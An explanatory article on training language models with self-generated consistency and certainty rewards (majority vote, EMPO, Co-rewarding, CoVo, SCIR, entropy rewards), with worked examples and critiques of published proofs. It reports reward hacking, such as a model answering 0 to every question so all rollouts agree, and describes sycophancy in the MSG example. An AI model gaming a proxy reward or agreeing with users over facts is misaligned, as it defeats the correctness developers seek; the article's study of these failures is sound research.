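# Rewarding AI models for their own consistency, and how such rewards are gamed

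## What does it mean to reward a model for agreeing with itself?

A consistency reward is a training signal that developers compute from a language model's own behaviour, without using correct answers. It can measure how often the model's answers agree, how certain the model is of them, or whether they contradict one another. Developers use such rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system produces outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely.

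On reasoning tasks, a program usually sets the reward by comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a known answer, or by running the model's code against tests. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as central to recent progress in reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 series. But somebody has to supply the answers and tests. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that labelling on the necessary scale becomes impractical as tasks grow harder and more numerous. He, Zuo and colleagues add that reliable answers become harder to obtain at any price once models match or surpass human experts in a field.

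The argument from expertise is the more serious of the two, since money can solve the problem of labelling costs. But when nobody can write the answer key, it is also hard to notice that a substitute for it has gone wrong.

### Training with an answer key

For example, the answer to "What is 8 − 2 × 3?" is 2, because multiplication comes first. A common mistake is to work from left to right, which gives 18.

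Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution π_θ(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x, where θ is the model's adjustable parameters. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy. If a trainer samples eight rollouts for the question above, and five end with the answer 2 and three with 18, the checker gives each of the five a reward of 1 and each of the three a reward of 0.

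A policy-gradient update then moves θ a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward. Trainers usually subtract a baseline first, often the average reward of the rollouts for that prompt, so that each rollout is weighted by how much better or worse it did than the others. Here the baseline is 5/8, so each rollout ending in 2 gets a weight of +0.375 and becomes more probable, while each ending in 18 gets −0.625 and becomes less probable. If all eight rollouts had earned the same reward, every weight would be zero and the question would contribute nothing to the update.

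Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, typically the model as it stood before this stage of training. The full objective is then to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part, and β sets the price. If the reference model answers 2 five times in eight, a policy that becomes certain of 2 has a divergence of at least ln(8/5), or about 0.47. With β at 0.1, that minimum charge is about 0.05, against a gain of 0.375 in expected reward. The same charge would apply to a policy that became certain of 18 from the same starting share. The penalty depends on how far the policy has moved, and whether it moved towards the truth makes no difference to it.

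### Training without one

Without an answer key, the trainer can still use the fact that five of the eight rollouts agree. It treats their shared answer as a pseudo-label, an answer produced by the model itself that stands in for the real one. Rollouts that match the pseudo-label earn 1 and the others earn 0. The baseline is still 5/8, so matching rollouts still get +0.375 and the others −0.625. Zuo and colleagues used this majority-vote reward in TTRL.

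Agreement is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the trainer optimises in place of the real goal, which is correctness. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, or that damage it. He et al. call rewards such as agreement intrinsic, because they come from the model alone. They contrast these with external rewards, which come from a check that does not depend on the model's own state, such as running code or verifying a proof.

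### Scoring several responses together

Majority voting belongs to a larger family of methods, and *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, first released in March 2026) proposed a general form for that family. The paper starts from a limitation of ordinary training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of a given response to a given prompt, and reinforcement learning raises the expected reward of a response to a prompt. Both objectives are sums over prompts, with no term that depends on two prompts at once.

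Their illustration concerns MSG, the flavour enhancer. One user states that MSG is safe and asks the model to confirm it, and the model replies that MSG is totally safe. Another user states that MSG is harmful, and the model agrees with that too, advising against eating too much. Each reply looks reasonable by itself and earns a high reward. Side by side, the replies show that the model's answer follows the user's opinion, a failing known as sycophancy. A grader who sees one conversation at a time, and who does not know the facts about MSG, has no way to catch it. (A grader who did know them could mark one of the replies down, so the example has most force where no answer key exists.)

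Pres and colleagues therefore introduce a function φ that takes a whole set of prompts and responses and returns one score. Training raises its expected value,

E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)], with each yᵢ sampled from π_θ(· | xᵢ).

In the simplest version, the score φ is 0 when the responses are consistent and −1 when they are not. Responses are consistent if relation S holds between them whenever relation R holds between their prompts. For sycophancy, R holds when the prompts ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and S holds when the responses have the same meaning. If R does not hold, φ is 0 whatever the responses are.

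The MSG replies score −1. In the paper's example of a consistent pair, the model warns the first user that too much MSG is still not good and tells the second that research shows MSG is safe. That pair scores 0, but a pair of replies that both called MSG a poison would also score 0.

Pres and colleagues find φ attractive because, in their view, judging whether two answers fit together is often much easier than producing the right one, so a language model can do the judging at scale. Their framework also covers cases that require known answers. In calibration, for example, φ compares the confidence a model states with the share of questions it gets right, and computing that share requires an answer key.

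### Which responses to compare

Trainers who have no answer key mostly compare a model's samples for a single prompt, its answers to logically related questions, or its answers to reworded prompts. The arithmetic question can illustrate all three.

| Comparison | Prompts | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples for one prompt | "What is 8 − 2 × 3?", eight times | 2 every time | 18 every time | a mixture of 2 and 18 |
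| Logically related questions | The same question, and "Is 8 − 2 × 3 greater than 10?" | 2 and no | 18 and yes | 2 and yes |
| Reworded prompts | The same question, and "Take two times three away from eight" | 2 and 2 | 18 and 18 | 18 and 2 |

Comparing responses to the same prompt takes the least work, since nobody has to write a related question. The majority-vote reward works this way. Certainty rewards need only one response, because they measure how concentrated the model's token probabilities are (a token is a word or part of a word).

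Logical relations are harder to specify correctly than they look. Pres and colleagues imagine a model that has just learned the statement "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan", and they want it to reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, because the two conflict. Their rule requires the model to give different verdicts on contradictory statements. But both of these statements are false, because other emperors followed Meiji and his era came after the feudal one. A model that correctly rejected both would score −1, while a model that accepted one and rejected the other would score 0. A looser rule that forbids only accepting both would not penalize the model for correctly rejecting both, but it would also give a perfect score to a model that rejected every statement.

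A reworded prompt may be a simple paraphrase, or it may include the user's opinion, as in the MSG case. Training a model to respond similarly to such prompts is called consistency training. Its purpose often differs from that of majority voting, where agreement matters only as a sign of correctness. In consistency training, the developer may want a steady answer for its own sake.

### Where the score enters training

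A trainer can use the score from the vote or φ directly as the reward. The policy-gradient update then works as it did with the answer key.

The score can also be one term in a larger objective, L(θ) + λE[φ], where L is an ordinary training objective, such as the likelihood of real data, and λ sets the weight of consistency relative to L. Pres and colleagues say both terms are generally necessary "to prevent trivial solutions". One such solution is a model that never says anything it could contradict.

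The score can also be used to filter training data. The trainer samples responses from the model, throws out those that fail the consistency test, and fine-tunes the model on the rest as if they were human-written examples. Earlier researchers fine-tuned models on majority-voted labels in a similar way. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) moves the vote inside the reinforcement-learning loop, so the model produces new labels as it changes. In a single round of filtering, the labels are fixed before training starts, so a wrong label doesn't lead to more wrong labels. Inside the loop, every update changes the distribution that produces the next labels, so both the model's improvements and its growing errors carry over into them. Repeated rounds of filtering create the same feedback, but more slowly.

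### Consistent and wrong

If five of the eight rollouts had ended in 18, the wrong answer, the pseudo-label would be 18. The five wrong rollouts would count for +0.375 each, and the three correct ones for −0.625 each. These are the same numbers as before with the answers exchanged, so the trainer can't detect the error from the vote count. When a question has one right answer, all correct responses agree, but responses can also agree on a wrong answer.

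The same holds for φ. Let p be the probability that the policy answers 2 to the original question and q the probability that it answers 2 to the reworded one, with 18 as the only alternative. The expected score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) − 1, which reaches its maximum of 0 when p and q are both 1 or both 0.

Taking more samples does not correct a majority vote when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this error from sampling error, where the most likely answer loses the vote by chance among a handful of rollouts. In the paper's analysis, which assumes two possible answers, sampling error shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. But if the policy gives the wrong answer, 18, with probability 0.6, a single rollout yields the wrong label 60% of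 the time, a majority of five 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that without outside supervision a trainer cannot generally identify questions where the most likely answer is wrong, because a wrong but decisive majority looks just as reliable as a right one.

How often this happens varies with the model and the subject. Majority-vote methods are based on the assumption that answers the model agrees on are usually correct. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that on complex reasoning tasks the most frequent answer is not always correct, and that a majority may reflect a systematic bias. According to He and colleagues, the success of such training depends on how well the model's confidence matches correctness before training begins.

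Training can also produce agreement that has nothing to do with the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, after 846 steps of training on science questions with a majority-vote reward. One question asked how much sucrose was needed to make a solution of a given strength, and another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model reached the correct result for both in its written reasoning, including 68.4 grams for the sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer to each. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so they received the maximum reward of 1.0.

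## How are agreement and certainty turned into a score?

The model in that experiment earned the full reward for answering 0 because a majority vote compares final answers and ignores the reasoning before them. Other consistency rewards use more of the model's output, such as the whole spread of its answers, its answers to a reworded version of the question, or the intermediate steps of its reasoning. Certainty rewards use only the token probabilities. These scores differ in what a trainer needs to compute them and in which rollouts they favour.

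Most of these ideas are older than reasoning models. In 2004, Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio trained classifiers to make confident (low-entropy) predictions on unlabelled examples. In 2013, Dong-Hyun Lee trained classifiers on their own confident predictions as if these were labels, and called them pseudo-labels. Certainty rewards descend from both methods, according to He et al. Agreement rewards descend from self-consistency decoding, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. It samples several chains of reasoning and keeps the most common final answer, without changing the model.

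### Majority vote, step by step

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* presents a method named Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), which repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a small batch of prompts (16 in the main experiments) and sample 32 rollouts for each.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout. Leave rollouts without a readable answer out of the vote, and drop the prompt if no rollout has one.
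3. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
4. Set the reward r(y) to 1 if the answer in rollout y equals the pseudo-label, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Make one policy-gradient update with these rewards, then start again with the changed model.

Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks typically samples 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt anyway, so the vote adds no computing cost.

TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) uses the same reward. Zuo and colleagues apply it to the unlabelled questions of the same benchmark they then use to evaluate the model. They sample 64 rollouts for the vote but train on only 32 of them to save computation. They train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which gives each rollout an advantage, the weight it carries in the update. GRPO calculates this by subtracting the prompt's mean reward from the rollout's reward and dividing by the standard deviation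 of the prompt's rewards.

The "majority" rule here is strictly a plurality rule. As Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the most common answer wins even without half the votes.

Suppose that of eight rollouts, five answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9, and that the correct answer is 15. The table compares the majority vote with a cluster score, which is the share of rollouts that gave the same answer.

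| Answer | Rollouts | Reward with an answer key | Vote reward | Vote reward minus mean | Cluster score | Cluster score minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 0 | 1 | +0.375 | 5/8 | +0.156 |
| 15 (correct) | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.625 | 2/8 | −0.219 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.625 | 1/8 | −0.344 |

Under the vote, the five wrong rollouts earn 1 and the mean reward is 0.625. Only the rollout that answered 9 receives the reward an answer key would have given it, so the reward accuracy (the share of rollouts with the right reward) is 1/8.

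A wrong pseudo-label lowers reward accuracy less when the wrong answers are scattered. If two of eight rollouts give the wrong answer 12 and the other six give six different wrong answers, the label is 12, but those six still correctly earn 0, so reward accuracy is 6/8. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In their test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the vote produced the right label for only 37% of the problems at the start of training, yet reward accuracy was 92%. The model's most frequent answer made up 16.6% of its predictions.

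That 92% overstates how useful the signal is, however. In the scattered example, every correct reward is a 0, and only the two rollouts that answered 12 have a positive advantage. The update therefore makes 12, which is also wrong, more likely and the six other wrong answers less likely.

### The size of a cluster

A vote gives the same rewards whether the three losing rollouts agree with each other or not. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* criticises it for reducing the whole distribution of answers to one winner. The cluster score keeps more of that distribution. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, use it in a method named Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO). The trainer samples G rollouts, groups those whose answers mean the same, and gives each rollout the score

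r(y) = |c(y)| / G

where |c(y)| is the number of rollouts in its cluster.

Under the cluster score, the correct rollouts in the example, which are the runner-up cluster, now score higher than the lone 9 but still below the mean. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantage is −1.07, up from −1.29 under the vote, while that of the 9 falls from −1.29 to −1.68. The wrong majority still gains the most, with an advantage of +0.76 instead of +0.77.

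The method takes its name from semantic entropy, the uncertainty over meanings instead of exact wordings:

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), with p(c) = |c| / G.

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the rollouts agree. With eight rollouts, it is ln 8, or 2.08 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms), when they all differ, and 0.90 when they split into groups of five, two and one. EMPO trains only on prompts whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. Its developers consider answers above the upper threshold too unreliable to learn from, and they see little left to gain and a risk of overconfidence below the lower one.

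EMPO does not need a final answer in a fixed format, but it does need a way to tell whether two answers are equivalent. For mathematics, it uses regular expressions (text-matching rules). For free-form answers, a small language model can check whether each answer implies the other. The developers still describe the training as unsupervised because the helper model checks only whether answers match, not whether they are correct.

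Other variants keep the vote but change how it rewards answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) labels the winning answer as positive only if the vote meets strict consensus criteria, and uses negative labels to rule out some of the other answers. It also describes RESTRAIN, a method that weights pseudo-labels softly and penalises low-confidence responses.

### A vote from a second wording

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, take the pseudo-label from a different prompt. Their method, also known as Co-Reward, pairs each question x with a paraphrase x′ and samples G rollouts for both. The trainer holds a majority vote for each wording and then swaps the labels:

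- a rollout for x earns 1 if its answer matches the vote on x′, and 0 otherwise
- a rollout for x′ earns 1 if its answer matches the vote on x, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the original question again produces five 12s, two 15s and a 9, and the paraphrase produces five 15s and three 12s. The original's rollouts are now scored against the paraphrase's majority answer, 15, so the two correct ones earn 1 and all eight rewards are right. But the paraphrase's rollouts are scored against the original's majority answer, 12, so the three wrong ones earn 1, the five correct ones earn 0, and all eight rewards are wrong. In total, 8 of the 16 rewards are right, compared with 9 if each wording had used its own vote.

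In this case, the swap pushes the model's answers to each wording towards the other wording's winning answer, 15 for one and 12 for the other, whereas separate votes would have reinforced each wording's own winning answer. This does not make the labels more accurate. If 12 had won the vote for both wordings, the rewards would have been the same as under ordinary voting.

He and colleagues give a different formula for this method. A rollout earns one point for matching the vote on its own question and another for matching the vote on the paraphrase. Under that formula, every answer of 12 or 15 to the original question would earn 1 point. The original paper uses only the swapped votes.

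The method requires a paraphrase that preserves the answer, as well as answers that a program can extract. A second version needs no paraphrase. It takes the vote from a teacher, a copy of the policy whose parameters follow the policy's with a delay:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × policy

The rollouts being trained therefore no longer elect their own label, although the teacher still learns everything from the policy.

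### Agreement along the way

None of these scores uses the reasoning itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes CoVo, which does so by measuring whether a rollout's intermediate steps lead towards its answer.

The trainer splits a rollout into T steps, for instance at line breaks. State sᵢ consists of the prompt and the first i steps. The distance from a state to a candidate answer a is the average surprise of the answer's tokens, given that state:

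d(sᵢ, a) = −(1/m) Σⱼ log π_θ(aⱼ | sᵢ, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

where m is the number of tokens in the answer. The candidates are all the different answers that the rollouts for this prompt reached. CoVo then computes two quantities for each rollout:

- Consistency (Con) is the share of its states that are closer to its own final answer than to any other candidate.
- Volatility (Vol) is the position of the last state that is closer to some other candidate, divided by T.

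Suppose a rollout ends in 12 and has four states, numbered 0 to 3. If only state 2 is closer to 15 than to 12, consistency is 3/4 and volatility is 2/4. If only state 0 is closer to 15, consistency is still 3/4 but volatility is 0. On a mathematics benchmark and a general-knowledge benchmark, the CoVo researchers found that correct rollouts approach their answers early and stay close, while incorrect ones fluctuate and settle late.

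The simplest way to combine the two is to average Con − Vol over all the rollouts that share a final answer. The researchers worried that outliers would distort this average, so they treat each rollout as an arrow of length Con and angle Vol, add the arrows in each answer group, and divide the length of the sum by the number of rollouts G in the group:

r = (1/G) ‖Σ Conᵢ × [cos Volᵢ, sin Volᵢ]‖

They argue that this score, like the simple difference, rises with consistency and falls with volatility. But the score does not always fall with volatility, because volatility affects the length of a sum of arrows only through the angles between them. If a group contains the two rollouts just described, the score is 0.73. If both rollouts strayed at state 2, the score would be 0.75, although the group would be more volatile. For an answer that only one rollout gave, like the 9 in the earlier example,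 volatility has no effect and the score equals the rollout's consistency. The simple difference falls with volatility in all of these cases.

CoVo also adds a curiosity bonus, which is larger for steps the model found improbable, minus a term that keeps a few very unlikely tokens from dominating. The bonus is meant to keep the answers varied, because the main score needs at least two different answers to compare. If every rollout ends in 0, for example, every state is automatically closest to 0 and consistency is perfect. The method also needs token probabilities, an extractable answer, and a distance between each state and each candidate answer.

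### Agreement between a model's own judges

Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no final answer to count. Developers often train models for these tasks with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. In a self-rewarding language model, the model being trained also chooses the preferred response.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, start from the fact that such a model contains two judges. One is explicit: the trainer shows the model both responses and records the probability Q that it names the first as better. The other is implicit in what training has done to the model's probabilities:

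P = σ(β log[π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π_θ(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is a scaling constant. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the first response and left that of the second unchanged, P is 2/3.

The two judges should agree, since both express the same model's preferences. In Mistral-7B, they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs over three rounds of training, about the rate expected by chance.

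The proposed remedy, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards (SCIR), penalises disagreement through the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

L = 1[P is confident] × (KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)) + 1[Q is confident] × (KL(P ‖ Q) + H(P))

A judge counts as confident when the probability of its preferred response exceeds a threshold τ. Each KL term pulls one judge towards the other, which stays fixed for that term. If P is 0.9, Q is 0.6 and τ is 0.8, only P is confident, so only the first half applies. The KL term is then 0.31, the entropy H(Q) is 0.67, and training moves Q towards 0.9. The entropy terms reward decisiveness because two judges that always answered 0.5 would agree perfectly but provide no useful training signal.

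The full loss adds the ordinary DPO loss, but only for pairs where both judges choose the same winner. Zhou and colleagues average the explicit judge's scores over four prompts, using two templates with the responses in both orders, to reduce the effects of wording and order. SCIR doesn't need an extractable answer, but it needs a reference model and a model that can follow judging instructions. If both judges pick the worse response with high certainty, the penalty is almost zero and the pair is also used for DPO training.

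### Certainty scores

At each position t in a rollout, the model samples the next token from a probability distribution pₜ over its vocabulary. In the table, n is the number of tokens in the rollout, qₜ is the probability of the sampled token, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The last column gives each formula's value for a single token sampled from a four-token vocabulary with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

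| Score | Method | Formula | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | 0.43 |
| Negative token entropy | RENT, EM-RL | −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ) | −0.94 |
| Average log-probability | EM-RL | (1/n) Σ log qₜ | −0.36 if the model sampled the likeliest token, otherwise −2.30 |
| Whole-sequence probability | RLSC | q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ | 0.7 or 0.1 |

Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty in Intuitor. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, use token entropy in RENT. For the example token the two calculations are

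entropy = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94 nats

self-certainty = ¼ ln(0.25/0.7) + ¾ ln(0.25/0.1) = −0.26 + 0.69 = 0.43 nats.

With four equally likely tokens, entropy would be at its maximum of 1.39 and self-certainty would be 0.

According to He and colleagues, minimising entropy is functionally similar to maximising the divergence from uniform, but the two can rank distributions in opposite orders. For example, one model might give one token a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, while a second gives two tokens 0.499 each and the other two 0.001 each. The first model has much lower entropy (0.17 against 0.71), which indicates more certainty, but the second has higher self-certainty, the measure of divergence from uniform (2.42 against 2.08). Entropy weights each token by its probability, whereas self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so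 it depends heavily on how close to zero the unlikely tokens' probabilities are. Zhao and colleagues prefer self-certainty because earlier work found it less biased towards long responses.

The other two scores depend on which tokens the model sampled. *Confidence Is All You Need* (2025) introduced RLSC (reinforcement learning via self confidence), which He and colleagues list as rewarding the probability of the entire response. This is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. If every sampled token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens scores 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003. The second score, the average log-probability, is −0.105 for both. He and colleagues describe it as the logarithm of the first score, but the formula they list also divides by the length, which removes the preference for short responses.

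Certainty and agreement are also closely related when certainty is measured by whole-sequence probability. The average of that probability over the policy's own rollouts is Σ π_θ(y|x)², the chance that two independent rollouts are identical word for word. The average cluster score is the same kind of sum, taken over answers instead of whole sequences. In the eight-rollout example, it is (5/8)² + (2/8)² + (1/8)², or 0.47, the chance that two draws from the eight, with replacement, give the same answer.

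Trainers can also choose which tokens to count. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence correlated with accuracy most strongly in the last few tokens of a response, around the final answer, and hardly at all in the early ones. RLSF, another method in He and colleagues' survey, scores only the answer's tokens. It uses the gap in probability between the two most likely candidates at each position (0.6 in the example).

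All these scores need access to the model's token probabilities, but none needs a vote, and those computed over the whole response do not need an extractable answer either. Prabhudesai and colleagues count this as a major advantage over majority voting, which cannot score long free-form responses. However, these scores are less closely tied to the answer. RENT would favour the two rollouts that correctly reached 15 if they had lower token entropy than the five that reached 12, but it would favour the wrong majority if they had higher entropy. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, caution that neither token entropy nor the probability of a response is the probability that the response is correct.

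One rollout is enough to compute a certainty score, but GRPO still compares several, and Intuitor samples seven per problem. If every rollout answered 12, a majority vote would reward them equally and the prompt would stop affecting the policy. A certainty reward could still change the policy, because the rollouts' token probabilities would differ. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so even tiny differences would produce advantages of the usual size.

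## Why does accuracy rise at first?

Early in training, consistency rewards often raise accuracy almost as much as rewards based on correct answers do. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* reports three SRT runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. One run used 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset, one used 919 problems from past AIME competitions, and one used DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems drawn mostly from a website for competition training. The researchers tested the model on other competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC) and averaged its accuracy over 32 rollouts per problem.

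Each run's peak accuracy was roughly double the untrained model's. On MATH and the AIME problems, the peak matched that of training with correct answers, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, SRT reached about 75% of the final accuracy of training with correct answers. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then declined, while the run with correct answers kept improving slowly. These figures slightly overstate SRT's performance, because finding the peak requires test problems with known answers.

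Other methods show similar gains. Zuo and colleagues reported that TTRL raised the same model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is about eight more correct answers. The model had also trained on those questions, without their answers. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on MATH problems with Intuitor's certainty reward. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% for training with correct answers. He and colleagues found that, early in training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a majority-vote reward matched or beat a reward based on correct answers on three competition tests.

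The gains are smaller for models that have already learned to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues ran TTRL as a comparison for their own method, CoVo, training on one set of problems and testing on others. The table gives their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | Untrained, vote of four | TTRL | Trained with correct answers (GRPO) |
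|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 47.0 | 48.2 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6 | 65.4 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.4 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 78.2 |

With 500 problems, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so the differences between the last two columns mean little. But voting among four answers achieves more than half of TTRL's gain in every row without any training. This suggests that much of TTRL's gain comes from teaching the model to give in one attempt the answer it would otherwise reach by voting.

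### Why a vote beats a single answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each rollout is right with probability 0.6. A vote of five is right when at least three of the rollouts are right, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.68.

The pseudo-label is therefore more accurate than the rollouts graded against it, and a policy that learned to match it would improve. But if each rollout is right with probability 0.4, the vote is right only 32% of the time, as in the earlier example where 18 was the more likely answer.

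*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* describes the favourable case as a generation–verification gap, where a model identifies correct answers more reliably than it produces them. According to the paper, training should help as long as this gap is positive at every update. But the gap shrinks as training succeeds. For example, a majority vote over five answers raises accuracy by 0.14 when individual accuracy is 0.8, but by only 0.05 when it is 0.95.

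The calculation above holds for any single question, because rollouts for one prompt are independent draws from the same policy. The common objection that voters share their mistakes applies when some questions are harder than others. If a model is right 80% of the time on half its questions and 40% of the time on the other half, its average accuracy is 60%, but a vote of five is right only 63% of the time, compared with 68% if all the questions were equally hard. With 101 rollouts, the vote's accuracy falls to about 51%, because it is almost always right on the easier half and almost always wrong on the harder half. A model that is always right on 60% of questions and always wrong on the rest gains nothing from voting.

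Voting usually works better when a question has many possible answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.4 and six wrong answers have 0.1 each, a vote of five picks the correct one about 60% of the time (with ties broken at random), compared with 32% when all the errors fall on one wrong answer. More rollouts would raise that 60% towards 100%, since the correct answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer. Voting therefore suits mathematics problems with numerical answers better than true-or-false questions. Having many possible answers offers no protection against a common mistake, such as working from left to right in 8 − 2 × 3.

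### From better labels to a sharper policy

A vote improves the labels, but the effect of training on the policy needs a separate explanation. He et al. derive one, which they call sharpening: training shifts probability towards the responses the model already favours, whether or not they are correct.

They start from the usual objective, with its KL penalty weighted by β. For a fixed reward r, a standard result gives the policy that maximises this objective:

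π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Under a majority-vote reward, this formula multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β) before rescaling and leaves the others as they were. If p is the total probability of the majority answer under the reference model, then

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p).

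In other words, an update that reaches this optimum multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β).

He and colleagues then make the updated policy the reference for the next update. With β = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. If that answer starts with a probability of 0.40, its odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4 over three updates, and its probability rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93.

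If that answer is correct, accuracy on the question rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the correct answer started at 30%, accuracy falls to about 3%. The relative probabilities of responses that share the majority answer never change, so sound reasoning does not become more likely relative to faulty reasoning that reaches the same answer.

Average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on some questions falls. Suppose that on six out of ten questions, the model's most likely answer is correct and has a probability of 0.5. On the other four, the most likely answer is wrong and the correct one has a probability of 0.2. Average accuracy starts at 0.38. Complete sharpening raises accuracy to 1 on the six questions and lowers it to 0 on the four, for an average of 0.60. On this account, sharpening can't raise the average any further, because 0.60 is the share of questions on which the model's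 most likely answer was correct from the start.

### What the theorem assumes

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates drive the probability of the initial majority answer to 1. They make two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum described above.

In the main text, they state the second assumption more weakly, requiring only that the majority's probability rise at each update. That would not be enough, because a probability can rise forever without reaching 1. For example, if it rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and each later increase is half the previous one, it never passes 0.7. The proof in their appendix uses the stronger version.

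The theorem also implies that once p is close to 1, each update multiplies the remaining probability, 1 − p, by about e^(−1/β), which is 0.37 when β is 1. This rate is exact only if each update reaches the optimum, and a real policy-gradient step covers only part of the distance to it. If each step covered 1% of that distance, the remaining probability would shrink by about 0.6% per update.

The first assumption is most likely to hold when the trainer samples many rollouts and one answer has a clear lead. If two answers have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, a vote among eight rollouts will often choose the runner-up, and successive updates will push the model in different directions. To test the assumption, He and colleagues trained on four individual MATH-500 problems with 1,024 rollouts for each vote, far more than the eight in their usual runs. The majority answer never changed. Its share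 rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to between 98.5% and 99.8% after 50 steps. On one problem it was 12.7% at the first step, 39.4% at the tenth and 91.1% at the twentieth.

These runs confirm the direction of sharpening under conditions that favour stability. They don't test the formula for its speed, because He and colleagues' default settings have no KL penalty and so provide no value for β.

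Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the first proposition of the CoVo paper. They claim gradient ascent on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, and that reward hacking follows if that answer is wrong. They assume the KL penalty is negligible, the vote always selects the policy's most likely answer, and the policy is tabular, meaning it has a separate adjustable number for every possible response.

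They show that the answer's log-probability keeps rising and cannot exceed 0, and conclude that it must converge to 0. But this proves only that it converges to some value, as with the sequence above. The gap is easy to close under their assumptions. In a tabular policy, the log-odds of the rewarded answer rise at a rate of at least p(1 − p), where p is the answer's probability. This bound approaches zero only if p approaches 0 or 1, and since p is rising, it can only approach 1.

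The tabular assumption matters more. It implies that training on one question leaves the answers to others unchanged, but a neural network's answers all depend on the same parameters, so changing one can change the others too.

### Sharpening without a vote

He and colleagues extend the argument to certainty rewards. When the reward is a response's average log-probability, the optimal update multiplies the response's reference probability by its current probability raised to the power 1/(βn), where n is the number of tokens in the response. If the reference is the current policy, this gives the current probability raised to the power 1 + 1/(βn), then rescaled.

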